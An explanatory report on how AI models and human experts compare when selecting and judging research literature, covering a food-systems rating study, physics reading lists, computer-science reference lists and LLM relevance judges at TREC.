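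Judging by their titles, nine of the 31 papers on each printed list are about the Global South. Claude's nine include studies of street vendors in Nanjing, shrimp farmers in Vietnam and school meals in Brazil. The lists therefore give little support to the claim by Lahlou and colleagues that the human selection included more work from outside the dominant Western research community. The titles don't settle who wrote the papers, though, since a study of Vietnam can come from a Dutch university. Claude's picks were slightly newer, with a median publication year of 2020, compared with 2018 for the humans' picks.

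Claude's comments on the papers suggest a simpler criterion. It gave one star to five of the human picks, and the reasons are much alike:

- a statistical study of poorer countries lacked "ground-level insights";
- an analysis of Danish newspapers didn't deal with "practitioner realities";
- a comparison of Curitiba and Accra was mostly about urban planning;
- a paper on research methods had little direct bearing on food systems on the ground;
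- a study of the skills of Greek agronomists offered few insights into transitions and had small samples.

These objections closely follow the project description, with its emphasis on interviews, practitioners and food. None of them is that a paper was too unusual. Claude's comments often mention the Socioscope by name, so Claude evidently had that description too.

Claude applied the same standard to famous scholars. In 2023 Frank Geels, the scholar most closely associated with the Multi-Level Perspective, published an overview with two co-authors in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), one of the best-known scientific journals. Claude gave it one star because it had no original fieldwork, while both humans gave it two. Claude's low rating suggests that it didn't simply favour mainstream work.

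Gouttebroze and Madera read the brief more loosely. Their joint favourites include a paper on electric cars in Norway and another on generating power from sugar-cane waste in Mauritius. Claude gave each of these two stars and remarked that they weren't really about food. The humans presumably saw something in them that the project could use. If so, the raters did have different criteria, as Lahlou and colleagues believe, but the difference was that Claude judged how well papers fit the written brief, while the humans judged how useful they were, knowing more than the brief contained. This reading is also uncertain, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its grades. A researcher could easily test it by giving the model a fuller brief and seeing whether the overlap rises.

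Mainstreaming is a more plausible explanation for ChatGPT's ratings. ChatGPT gave the Geels overview three stars and called it "foundational". It also gave three stars to four other PNAS papers, including one on solar power in the United States that both humans and Claude had given one star. Its comments often include words such as "seminal" and "pivotal". However, the instructions list "seminal" as a possible description of a three-star paper, and a model could easily take that to mean famous. ChatGPT also gave six other PNAS papers only one or two stars, so the journal's prestige wasn't enough for three stars.

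At least one disagreement was due to a mistake by Claude. Both humans gave three stars to a study of animal welfare in Dutch pig farming. Claude gave it two, commenting that it duplicated another entry, but that entry is a paper about political ecology by different authors.

Other studies make mainstreaming more plausible when models supply the references themselves. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references that ten models had produced in four fields. The real ones had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while a typical paper in those fields has 50 to 100. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared six models' citations with the human ones in 1,746 papers on language technology. The models cited popular and older papers too often, especially when contrasting one work with another, where human authors tended to cite recent,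 little-known work. The models were also less critical of what they cited.

Choosing from a fixed set of papers is a different task, because the obscure papers are visible too. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to this in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, showing eleven models random panels of 30 real papers and letting them choose up to ten. The titles and abstracts were genuine, but the researchers made up the authors, changed the years, and hid the journals and citation counts. All eleven models still concentrated heavily on a narrow subset of the papers. They couldn't see which papers were famous, so they must have been responding to something in the content.

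That fits the agreement between ChatGPT and Claude, and it strengthens the case that models share preferences. It doesn't show that those preferences are mainstream. Alemohammad and colleagues compared the models with a chooser who has no preferences, and a group of human experts might also concentrate their choices on a few papers.

### One model, two lists, two reviews

Lahlou and colleagues also tested how starting from different papers affects a literature review. On a single day, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write two 1,500-word reviews, Review A from Claude's 31 papers and Review B from the humans' 31. The printed instructions for both reviews were the same. Each was to cover the main theories (particularly the Multi-Level Perspective), how transitions happen, how places differ, who takes part, and what helps or hinders change.

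By the authors' account, Review A was smooth, mainstream and politically neutral. It was built around the Multi-Level Perspective, presented other theories as refinements of it, and recommended future research on power and the Global South. Review B was critical and political. It described competing theories and their contradictions, gave more space to inequality, and linked today's food system to colonial history. In the authors' view, it showed that some of the research Review A called for already existed. But Review B also had a weakness, because it criticised the Multi-Level Perspective without explaining it.

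Lahlou and colleagues suspect that Claude gives ideas space in proportion to how often they appear in the papers it reviews, regardless of their importance. If that's right, changing a few papers can shift the emphasis of a whole review. A human author who knows the field would explain the dominant theory even if every paper under review attacked it.

The claim that a model's selection leads to a bland review and an expert's to a critical one rests on a single pair of texts. Claude wrote only one review from each list, so nobody knows how much two reviews from the same list would differ. The authors judged the tone themselves, knowing which review was which. In a later assessment, which they print in full, Claude contradicted them on a central point by describing colonial history as completely absent from Review B.

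The two requests may also have differed. Claude's title for Review B includes the words "A Human-Curated Synthesis of Critical Scholarship", but the printed instructions don't mention humans choosing the papers or ask for criticism. Claude may have picked up both ideas from earlier messages in the same chat, which could account for some of the tone.

Review B also left out 11 of its 31 papers. Gouttebroze spent eight hours finding the gaps and adding the missing papers, longer than the authors would expect drafting a review from existing notes to take. The edited version, Review C, was about 3,300 words long. A model given a carefully chosen list may therefore still drop papers as it writes, and a reader who doesn't check the references won't notice.

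Lahlou then asked Claude to compare Reviews B and C and improve both. Claude returned a single text of 8,847 words, more than twice its target length. It was more radical than the earlier reviews and suggested that real change might require land occupations and food riots. A shorter version, Review E, was still more radical than Lahlou's own views. When asked to tone it down, Claude produced the milder Review F. The papers were the same throughout, so the difference between E and F came from the instructions, not the selection of papers.

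Lahlou and colleagues conclude that researchers should use models to sort a large set of papers and then read the important ones themselves. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) gives similar advice after testing AI tools against a published review of 102 articles on a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. The tools didn't synthesise the literature well, and one of the study's eight recommendations is that researchers judge each article's importance themselves.

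Claude gave one star to about a third of the food-systems papers. A team that discarded those unread would have saved about a third of the work but missed five of the 31 papers that the humans valued most. Keeping only Claude's three-star papers would have meant missing at least 22 of those 31.

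## Physics reading lists chosen by experts and by chatbots

In the food-systems study, all four raters graded the same 280 papers. Physicists gave chatbots a harder task in mid-2025, in which experts and models each had to find papers themselves before choosing among them. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (Hell, Vovk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts' and models' lists overlapped by less than 6%. But the experts thought that most of the best model's papers were relevant to their projects, so the small overlap isn't evidence that the model chose poorly.

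### Eight projects with one expert each

The projects ranged from the surroundings of merging black holes to the debris that lasers leave on ceramics. For each one, a graduate student or postdoc already working on the topic searched the literature in the usual way and chose up to 50 of the most important papers for the project. The same person also wrote two paragraphs, each at most three sentences long, on the project's background and goal.

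Other students, who had no experience of the project, put those paragraphs into a standard prompt and gave it to ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT Deep Research (a mode that runs many searches before writing a report) and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three could search the web. Newer models have since replaced them.

The experts and the chatbots both sorted their papers into reviews, highly cited papers, recent papers and others, but their instructions differed. The experts chose the "most important" papers, while the chatbots were told to list "relevant" ones and only refereed work. For the experts, "other" meant papers that set the stage for a topic, such as those from large sky surveys. The prompt's only description of this group was "Other papers that may be relevant".

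The experts chose 194 papers in total, about 24 per project.

| Model | Papers listed | Shared with the experts | Share of the experts' 194 | Jaccard overlap | Shared or judged relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 219 | 17 | 8.8% | 4.3% | 135 (62%) |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 157 | 18 | 9.3% | 5.4% | 137 (87%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 325 | 11 | 5.7% | 2.2% | 168 (52%) |

The headline figure of less than 6% is the Jaccard overlap. The 18 papers on both lists make up 9.3% of the experts' list and 11.5% of Deep Research's.

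Hell and colleagues also counted a paper as shared only if the experts and the model had put it in the same group. If an expert called a paper recent and the model called it highly cited, they counted it as two papers. This rule lowers the overlap, though probably not by much. When the researchers later checked the models' references for errors, they ignored the groups, and the number of papers that only a model had listed fell by six for ChatGPT-4o, eight for Gemini and none for Deep Research. Even if experts had listed all of those papers in a different group, the share of the experts' list that the model also listed would rise only to 12% for ChatGPT-4o and 10% for Gemini.

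### What the experts thought of the models' papers

After the searches, each expert marked the papers in the models' lists that were irrelevant to the project. Deep Research did best, with 20 irrelevant papers out of 157. Gemini listed twice as many papers as Deep Research, and the experts rejected nearly half of them. Hell and colleagues give lower rates of irrelevance (21% for ChatGPT-4o, 6% for Deep Research and 31% for Gemini) because they divided by the combined list of expert and model papers. As shares of each model's own list, the rates are 38%, 13% and 48%.

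Deep Research therefore found 119 papers that the experts considered relevant but hadn't listed. Hell and colleagues describe these as papers that the humans missed, but an expert might have known a relevant paper and left it out because it wasn't among the most important. The experts had room for more, since they listed an average of 24 papers and could have listed 50. The researchers could have asked them which of the 119 they had already seen and which they would now add.

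The experts also knew that the papers came from chatbots, and only one person judged each project. A companion study avoided both problems, but it tested research plans, not reading lists. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, had four physicists score one-page plans for the same eight projects without knowing who had written them. The human plans averaged 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans 3.51, but the reviewers often disagreed with one another. A second physicist might well have disagreed about which papers were relevant, too. Using a model as the judge could introduce a different bias, since Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 both scored the AI plans about 0.9 points higher than the human ones.

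### Searching and judging at the same time

The candidate pool was open, so a paper missing from either list may have been rejected or never found. Cohen's kappa cannot be calculated for these lists because it depends on how many papers both sides left out, and that number is unknown.

A large supply of good papers can also keep the overlap low. Suppose 300 papers would suit a project equally well, and two people with perfect judgement each pick 25 of them at random. They'll share about two papers (25 × 25 / 300), or 8% of each list. The number 300 is invented, though researchers who screen studies for systematic reviews have ways of estimating how many relevant papers both sides missed. The result is close to the average of 2.3 papers per project that the experts and Deep Research shared.

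Hell and colleagues had no second expert on any project, so they couldn't measure how far two physicists would have agreed. The best substitute is an old experiment by Saracevic and Kantor (1988), *A Study of Information Seeking and Retrieving. III. Searchers, Searches, and Overlap*, in which five experienced professional searchers worked separately on each of 40 written questions. On average, two searchers shared 17% of the items they retrieved, or 18% counting only relevant and partly relevant items. In 59% of the comparisons they shared 5% or less. An overlap of 9% between an expert and Deep Research is about half the human average, but well within the human range. The comparison is loose because the searchers listed everything they retrieved, while the physicists made a selection.

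Items retrieved by more searchers were more likely to be relevant. Of the items that only one of the five searchers retrieved, 47% were at least partly relevant, compared with 64% of those that two retrieved and 73% of those that three retrieved. If this also holds for chatbots, papers on both the expert's and the model's lists are a good place to start reading, but a paper on only one list still has a fair chance of being relevant.

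Models also find different sources when they repeat a search. *Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision* (2026) ran several research tools twice with the same set-up and compared the sources that each tool found. The Jaccard overlap between the two runs was 28% for Consensus, 25% for ChatGPT, 18% for You.com and 12% for Perplexity. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) also found little overlap in references when deep-research tools from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI repeated a report. We can hardly expect an expert's list to match a model's list more closely than a second list from the same model would. Hell and colleagues report only one list per model for each project, so they can't say how much of the gap between experts and models was run-to-run variation.

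Some of this variation may arise after the search. In *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026) put the same ten questions to Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, twice, four days apart. On one question, about measuring the social impact of research, Asta retrieved 250 passages and 14 abstracts both times, but cited 24 papers in the first report and 35 in the second.

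*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* tested searching separately from judging. In July and August 2026, it asked five AI tools for every refereed article that contains the exact phrase "Spanish plume". This criterion requires no judgement, so a difference of taste can't explain any missing articles. The best tool, OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, found 42 of the 102 known articles, and all five together found 57.

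The tools missed articles mainly because they couldn't access them. After one of the researchers logged in to a university library, Codex found 82 of the 102 articles, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, went from 15 to 79. In their searches, the five tools had each found between 4 and 12 of the 18 articles that discuss the plume at length. When the researchers supplied all 102 articles as files, the three tools they tested each recognised all 18, but they also overrated many articles that mention the plume only in passing.

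Paywalls probably mattered less in the study by Hell and colleagues, because physicists and astronomers post most of their papers on free servers. But the study had no equivalent test with a fixed candidate pool. Although the experts judged the models' papers, nobody asked the models to judge the experts' papers. If Deep Research had also rated most of the experts' 194 papers as relevant, the small overlap would have resulted mainly from searching and from having many good papers to choose from. If it had rejected them, that would have been evidence of different criteria.

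### Keywords and foundations

Hell and colleagues think the experts and the models used different criteria. From the titles on the lists, they concluded that the models kept close to each project's keywords, while the experts also chose foundational papers and work from neighbouring fields. This is only an impression, as they didn't measure how close each paper was to the project description.

The clearest example is a project on Yang–Mills theory, which describes force fields that interact with themselves. The project is about whether such a field, if it has mass, could have driven inflation, the very rapid expansion of the early universe. The expert chose only 14 papers, which leaned towards basic field theory, with and without the mass, and included some applications to cosmology. ChatGPT-4o mostly listed models of inflation, and both it and a newer ChatGPT model stayed close to cosmology.

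The experts may have had an advantage because they knew more about the projects. Hell and colleagues explain that the Yang–Mills project grew out of a recent result on what happens to the theory as the mass shrinks to zero. The two paragraphs the chatbots received mention adding a mass but omit this result, and all five of their sentences refer to inflation or the expansion of the universe. A student who got only those paragraphs might have stayed with cosmology too. Hell and colleagues speculate that the project's original motivation led the expert to search more widely.

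This resembles the food-systems study, in which Claude seemed to judge papers against the written brief while the researchers drew on knowledge that the brief didn't contain. Saracevic and Kantor found the same difficulty among human searchers in another part of their experiment. For the same set of questions, searchers' average recall was 18% when they used only the words of the written question and 32% when they listened to a recording of the person explaining the problem and what the information was for. Giving the chatbots a fuller account of each project would be an easy way to test whether their reliance on keywords comes from the models or from the prompt.

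The counts by type of paper don't fit a simple contrast between keywords and foundations.

| Type of paper | Chosen by the experts | Also listed by ChatGPT-4o | Also listed by Deep Research | Also listed by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 12 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Highly cited | 51 | 7 | 12 | 4 |
| Recent | 102 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Other | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The highly cited group was meant for foundational work, such as the first proposal of a theory. Deep Research matched 24% of the experts' papers in that group but only 6% of their recent ones. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the models' main weakness were neglecting foundational work. Two experts would probably also agree more on the classics than on recent papers, because a field has few classics and many recent papers. The failure to match any of the 29 "other" papers may be partly due to the prompt, which didn't explain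 that the experts used this group for papers that set the stage.

The experts also chose proportionally fewer reviews, which made up 6% of their papers and between 16% and 26% of each model's. Someone who already works on a topic has less need of an introduction to it. The prompt put reviews first and didn't specify how much the reader knew.

*Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) examined 108 disagreements between people and small models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, over which software-engineering papers to include in a review. The researchers attributed only eight of the disagreements to too much weight on keywords. In ten others, the abstract didn't make the topic clear enough, so a model rejected a paper that people had kept. Reliance on wording was therefore a minor cause of disagreement when people and models judged the same set of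 papers. It could matter more in an open search, where the choice of search terms determines which papers a model sees.

### Errors in the references

Hell and colleagues checked the 641 model references that the experts hadn't listed. They classed 211 (33%) as correct in every detail, 408 (64%) as references to real papers with at least one wrong detail, and 22 (3%) as invented.

| Model | References checked | Fully correct | Real paper with an error | Invented |
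|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 196 | 46 (23%) | 149 (76%) | 1 (1%) |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 139 | 108 (78%) | 31 (22%) | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 306 | 57 (19%) | 228 (75%) | 21 (7%) |

The most common mistake was the wrong first author, which affected 306 references, followed by a wrong title, which affected 181.

The true number of invented references may be higher than 22. The researchers first looked up each reference by its DOI, the permanent code that identifies a publication. If the code led to any real paper, they compared the details and recorded the differences as errors. An invented paper with another paper's DOI would have counted as a real paper with mistakes. In 54 cases, none of the title, first author, year and journal matched. Some of these may have been real papers listed with the wrong DOI, and others may have been invented.

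Wrong titles could also have reduced the overlap, because Hell and colleagues matched papers by title. If Gemini found a paper on the expert's list but got its title wrong, they could have missed the match. This can't have affected Deep Research's overlap much, because it had only 31 faulty references.

### Later models

In July 2026, Hell and colleagues gave the Yang–Mills task to a newer model, ChatGPT Pro 5.5. It listed 44 papers, all real and with correct details. But only four were among the expert's 14, the same number ChatGPT-4o had matched a year earlier.

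One project is enough to show a large improvement in accuracy. If one in ten of the newer model's references on this topic were faulty, it would produce a perfect list of 44 only about 1% of the time. But other subjects may be harder, especially those with older papers or poorer databases.

One project can't show whether agreement with experts has improved. Four out of 14 is 29%, but with so few papers the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 58%, so a large gain or loss could easily have gone undetected. Hell and colleagues also don't report how many of the newer model's other 40 papers the expert considered relevant. That number would have been more informative than the overlap.

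The two ChatGPT lists shared only seven papers, a Jaccard overlap of 9.5%. The overlap with the expert's list was 8.5% for ChatGPT-4o (after removing duplicates) and 7.4% for the newer model. Hell and colleagues say that the titles on the two ChatGPT lists were similar even where the papers differed. This suggests that two lists can cover the same topics with mostly different papers, so the small overlap with the expert's list isn't strong evidence that ChatGPT and the expert used different criteria.

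Agreement can be much higher when few papers qualify. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, asked seven research agents for papers published before 2005 that measured how strongly calcium binds to a protein in heart muscle. They compared the results with the 19 source papers for a table in a 2006 review. Over five runs, Claude Opus 4.8 found 54% of the 19 papers on average, and GPT-5.5 found 39%. These agents were newer than those in the main physics study, so the narrower question may not fully explain the better results.

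Newer models can still invent references. Five of the seven agents didn't, but 45% of the distinct papers that Qwen3.7-Plus cited and 29% of those that GLM-5.2 cited didn't exist. Results also varied widely between runs of the same agent. Claude Opus 4.8 found between 7 and 14 of the 19 papers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found between 1 and 7.

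## Reference lists in computer science papers compared with AI rankings

Published papers are a much larger source of expert choices than the eight physics projects, because every paper lists the works its authors cited. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) compared the references of 250 computer science papers with lists ranked by automated systems. Only 16.8% of the best system's first 20 picks were among the authors' own references. An LLM judge rated the systems' picks as more relevant than the references, and Sahu and colleagues conclude that reference lists aren't a sound standard for testing literature searches. They are probably right, but the ratings don't show that the systems chose better, because the judge gave higher ratings to papers closer in topic, and closeness of topic is only one reason to cite a paper.

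### Searching first, then ranking

All 250 papers date from June 2025, after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the references. The system processed each paper in three steps.

1. An LLM read the abstract and wrote ten search queries on different aspects of it, such as the method, the task and the data. The system ran these on arXiv, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, three large databases of research papers.
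2. The system added the works cited in the papers it had found, then the works cited in those, up to three steps away.
3. A ranker put the candidates in order by comparing the full text of the original paper with each candidate's title and abstract.

Sahu and colleagues tried three rankers. The first used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an open-weight model from 2025 that turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so the ranker could sort candidates by how close their embeddings were to the paper's. The second used a "debate" method from *LitLLMs, LLMs for Literature Review* (2024). An LLM, which Sahu and colleagues don't name, wrote arguments for and against citing each candidate, then estimated the probability that the paper would cite it. The third averaged the scores of the other two.

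### Most references found, few near the top

Keyword searches alone found at most about 15% of the references. Once the system also followed citations, its first 10,000 candidates included over 80% of them. The low overlap at the top therefore came mainly from the ranking, not the search.

The 80% figure may overstate how well the search works. The debate prompt includes an instruction to score any duplicate of the original paper zero, which suggests that the paper could be among the candidates. If the system then followed that paper's bibliography, it would have collected the references it was supposed to find. Sahu and colleagues don't say whether they prevented this. The ranking test would still be valid, since it only requires the references to be in the pool.

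The reference lists averaged 37 papers, counting only works on arXiv, so a typical list could have filled the embedding ranker's top 20. On average, 3.4 of the top 20 were from the reference list. Twenty random picks from 10,000 candidates would include fewer than 0.1 references on average, so the ranker did far better than chance. But only 22% of the references were in its top 100, and only 52% were in its top 1,000.

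### The judge's verdict

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, then graded the references and an equal number of top picks from each ranker. Its grades ran from 0 (different research area) to 5 (same research problem). Sahu and colleagues multiplied the grades by 20 and counted a score of 60 or more as at least moderately relevant.

| List | First 20 that the authors had cited | Average score | Scored 60 or more | Shared an author with the original paper |
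|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' references | – | 51.2 | 51.4% | 5.13% |
| Embeddings | 16.8% | 62.4 | 86.0% | 2.05% |
| Embeddings and debate | 14.7% | 62.4 | 87.8% | 1.92% |
| Debate | 9.6% | 45.6 | 62.1% | 1.52% |

The gap between 51% and 86–88% depends heavily on the cut-off for relevance. Another 38.2% of the human references scored exactly 40, the grade for papers that treat the subject as a secondary element. If 40 had counted as relevant, about 90% of the human references would have qualified, compared with 98% or more of the two strongest rankers' picks. The average scores differ by 11 points, or about half a grade.

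The two kinds of list also serve different purposes. The rankers could choose the closest matches from thousands of candidates, while the authors had to cite whatever they had used.

### Tools, foundations and the authors' own work

Sahu and colleagues list eighteen examples of references with low scores. A paper on recognising the stages of surgery cites ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. Another, on the safety of language models, cites PyTorch, a software library. Others cite Adam, a common method for training neural networks, or ResNet, an influential design for image recognition. These references resemble the foundational papers that the physicists chose but the chatbots mostly left out.

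Sahu and colleagues accept that such citations are defensible, but object that "citations of this kind" make up nearly half of human reference lists. Their data don't support this. All eighteen examples scored 0 or 20, and only about 10% of the references scored that low. Most of the references in the "nearly half" scored 40, and nobody counted how many of those were tools or foundations.

Human authors were also about 2.5 times as likely as the strongest rankers to cite a paper that shared an author with their own. Sahu and colleagues call this citing direct collaborators, but their definition describes self-citation, since at least one person wrote both papers. Papers by people who had collaborated with one of the authors made up another 7.0% of the human references and 5.0% to 5.4% of the strongest rankers' picks.

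Self-citation can't explain the low human scores. References that shared an author with the citing paper averaged 56.1, higher than the 50.9 to 52.6 for the rest. Without self-citations, the human average would have fallen by about a quarter of a point. The 5% self-citation rate isn't unusually high either. *A small world of citations?* (Wallace, Larivière and Gingras, 2011) found rates of around 20% in the natural sciences and 10% in the social sciences, although it counted only references less than about ten years old and didn't cover computer science.

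Researchers often cite themselves because they are continuing their own work, and their past also influences which other papers they cite. In *MUSES*, Pandey, Kwon and Yu (2026) tried to predict which works researchers would cite for the first time in their next paper. Rankings based on a researcher's own publications scored more than six times as high as rankings based on the publications of other researchers with similar topics. Two experts on the same subject would therefore probably produce rather different reference lists.

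Interviews have turned up many other reasons for citing. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), a review of research on citation, describes a study by Harwood that identified eleven functions of citations. It also describes a study by Willett in which independent readers and authors agreed only to a limited extent on why the authors had cited something. An outside judge, human or machine, may therefore see no point in a reference that the author had good reason to include. But some references are careless. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (2025) discusses "lazy author syndrome" and notes that a citation may reflect an author's reputation or a journal's visibility instead of the work's influence.

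### Models judging models' choices

The judge and the rankers had the same information: the full text of the original paper and the title and abstract of each candidate. The abstract of a paper about PyTorch doesn't mention language-model safety, so neither the judge nor an embedding ranker would have found much connection. The judge was told to look for topical overlap, similar methods and shared objectives. A ranker that sorts papers by similarity of meaning should do well by that standard, even if the authors would have had no use for some of its picks.

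The debate results support this explanation. The debate LLM had to predict what the paper would cite, and its picks averaged 45.6, below the average for the human reference list. If AI systems simply chose more relevant papers than people do, the judge should have scored the debate list above the human one as well. It gave higher average scores only to the lists from the two rankers that used embeddings.

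Using one model to assess another's ranking risks circularity, because both may share preferences that people don't have. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested this on web queries from TREC. They ranked passages once by human relevance grades and once by having Gemini 1.5 Flash compare them in pairs. They then scored the top ten of each ranking with the human grades and again with grades from Gemini 1.5 Pro.

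| Ranking | Score with human grades | Score with Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by human grades | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Made by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |

Changing the judge reversed the order of the rankings. The score of the human-sorted ranking fell, so a general tendency to give higher grades doesn't explain the reversal. But the experiment can't show which judge was right, because the human-sorted ranking was bound to score well on the same human grades used to sort it.

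The effect seems strongest when the ranker and the judge are closely related. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) re-ranked search results with an LLM judging tool. The same tool then gave the re-ranked results inflated scores and often disagreed with people about which of the top systems was better. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) used several rankers as judges and found that they rated their own rankings highest, followed by those of rankers from the same family.

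Sahu and colleagues avoided the most obvious version of this problem, because their judge comes from OpenAI and their embedding model from Alibaba. The unnamed debate model could be related to the judge, but its list got the lowest scores of the three. The more likely problem is that the embeddings and the judge both favoured closeness of topic.

### How authors judge their own references

Sahu and colleagues didn't check the judge's grades against human ratings, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The best available substitute is a much older study, which Ritchie, Robertson and Teufel describe in *Creating a Test Collection*. They asked researchers with papers at two 2005 computational linguistics conferences to state their research questions and judge how relevant each of their references was to each question. *Creating a Test Collection for Citation-based IR Experiments*, by Ritchie,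 Teufel and Robertson, gives the full scale, which included a low grade for references that might have been "dropped without damaging the informativeness" of the paper.

For 82 questions, the authors judged an average of 4.82 of their own references relevant and 3.38 irrelevant, or 59% relevant. In Cranfield 2, a similar experiment in the 1960s with papers on aerodynamics, the figure was 63%. The LLM judge's 51% is not far from these figures. The comparison is rough, because a reference that is irrelevant to one question may be relevant to another in the same paper. Ritchie and colleagues also dropped questions that had no relevant references, which raises the share.

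They then searched for relevant papers that the authors hadn't cited and asked the authors to judge them. The authors accepted an average of 6.57 per question, more than they had accepted from their own reference lists. If a search returned only relevant papers, with no preference for cited ones, just 42% of its results would be in the reference list. As with the physics lists, the overlap can be low even if every pick is good.

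The same experiment also casts doubt on the 86–88%. The researchers searched by hand and kept papers that looked relevant to them, but the authors accepted only about half of these. If authors were equally strict with the rankers' picks, they would reject many papers that the LLM judge rated relevant.

Closeness of topic also seems to be a poor guide to which related papers are useful. In *ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 184 lead authors looked back at 207 computer science projects and marked which earlier papers had helped or could have helped. The papers they credited were no closer in topic to the research question than the ones they rejected. All the rejected papers were either on the reference list or ranked highly by a search system, so topic may still separate related work from unrelated work.

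In a small check on one paper, co-authors who marked about seven papers per question recovered 43% to 60% of the first author's choices. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model from September 2026, recovered about half of the authors' choices across the whole set, but needed 20 picks per question. It may also have been trained on the finished papers.

Reference lists are also an imperfect record of which works helped. Pandey and colleagues asked authors which works had shaped or inspired their papers. Among 313 papers with complete reference lists, 10.6% of the works that authors named were missing from the list. The true share may be higher, because the survey form suggested up to eight works from the bibliography, which could have steered authors toward works they had cited.

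### Reporting both measures

Sahu and colleagues recommend using an LLM judge alongside reference lists, not in place of them, and reporting both results. Scoring against a reference list gives credit for tools, foundations and earlier methods that a topical judge would mark down, while the judge can credit related papers that the authors never cited. They also suggest measuring how varied each method's picks are. The debate ranker's picks were more varied than those of the embeddings.

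Reporting both measures would stop developers from treating every uncited paper as a mistake, but it wouldn't show whether the uncited papers would have helped the authors, because neither measure includes the authors' own judgments. Researchers could repeat the second stage of the experiment by Ritchie and colleagues by sending the 250 papers' authors the rankers' top uncited picks and asking which ones they wish they had known about.

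## Replacing human assessors in the evaluation of search engines

Sahu and colleagues used one language model to grade papers that other automated systems had picked. Search-engine developers do the same on a larger scale. Microsoft has used language models alongside human experts for most of Bing's internal quality tests since late 2022. At TREC in 2024, a model graded passages alongside the human assessors. It disagreed with them about many individual passages, but its grades ranked the competing search systems in almost the same order. Researchers disagree about whether this is good enough to replace human assessors.

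### How TREC scores a search system

Every team at TREC gets the same documents and topics, and its system returns a ranked list for each topic. Nobody can judge millions of documents, so the organisers merge the top results from all the systems (the first 20 from each, for example) into a pool. An assessor grades everything in the pool, and documents outside it count as irrelevant. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, estimates that the judging takes a team of six contractors two to four weeks for a typical TREC task.

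One of the most common scores calculated from these grades is nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which is higher when a system ranks the best documents first. Suppose the pool for a topic contains one passage with grade 3, one with grade 2, and the rest are irrelevant. A system ranks the grade-2 passage first, an irrelevant one second and the grade-3 passage third. In the usual version, a passage in first place earns its full grade, one in second place earns 63% of it and one in third earns 50%, so the system gets 2 + 0 + 1.5 = 3.5 points. The ideal order would get 3 + 1.26 = 4.26 points. The system's nDCG is therefore 3.5 / 4.26 = 0.82, where a perfect ranking scores 1. A number after the name gives the cutoff, so nDCG@20 covers only the first 20 results.

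### 77 runs judged by people and by GPT-4o

In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) compared human and automatic judging at TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds passages and a language model writes an answer from them. The comparison covers only the search step. Nineteen teams, including the organisers, submitted 77 runs, each a full set of ranked lists from one system. The 301 topics were recent Bing queries, so models were unlikely to have already seen relevance judgements for them.

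The automatic judge was UMBRELA, an open-source copy of Bing's method. It prompts GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, with a query, a passage and TREC's four grades. The model is asked to consider what the searcher probably wanted, how well the passage matches that and how trustworthy the passage is, and then to give one grade. *UMBRELA* (2024) had already found significant correlations with human judging on TREC data from 2019 to 2023. In the new study, human assessors working without help graded an average of 332 passages for each of 27 topics, and UMBRELA graded the same passages.

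| Score used to rank the runs | Kendall's tau, all 27 topics together | Kendall's tau, average for single topics |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@20 | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| nDCG@100 | 0.944 | 0.767 |
| Recall in the first 100 results | 0.929 | 0.829 |

At a tau of 0.890, the first figure in the table, about one pair of runs in 18 is in opposite order in the two rankings. On a single topic, more than one pair in five was. Most of this difference comes from averaging over topics. With random sets of nine topics, tau fell to about 0.77.

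Replacing one human assessor with another has a similar effect, with taus of about 0.9 in experiments by Voorhees and by Parry and colleagues. Those experiments used different data, though, and Upadhyay and colleagues didn't have the time or budget for a second human assessor on the same topics.

Agreement on the best passages was much lower. Based on the study's averages, UMBRELA gave its top grade to about 890 passages for the 27 topics, and the assessors gave theirs to about 730. Only 263 passages got the top grade from both, which is 30% of UMBRELA's and 36% of the assessors', a Jaccard overlap of about 19%. Random picks from the pools would have matched roughly 8% of the time. The assessors put another 384 of UMBRELA's top passages just one grade lower, so most of the disagreements over its top passages were small. Claude's grades in the food-systems study showed the same pattern.

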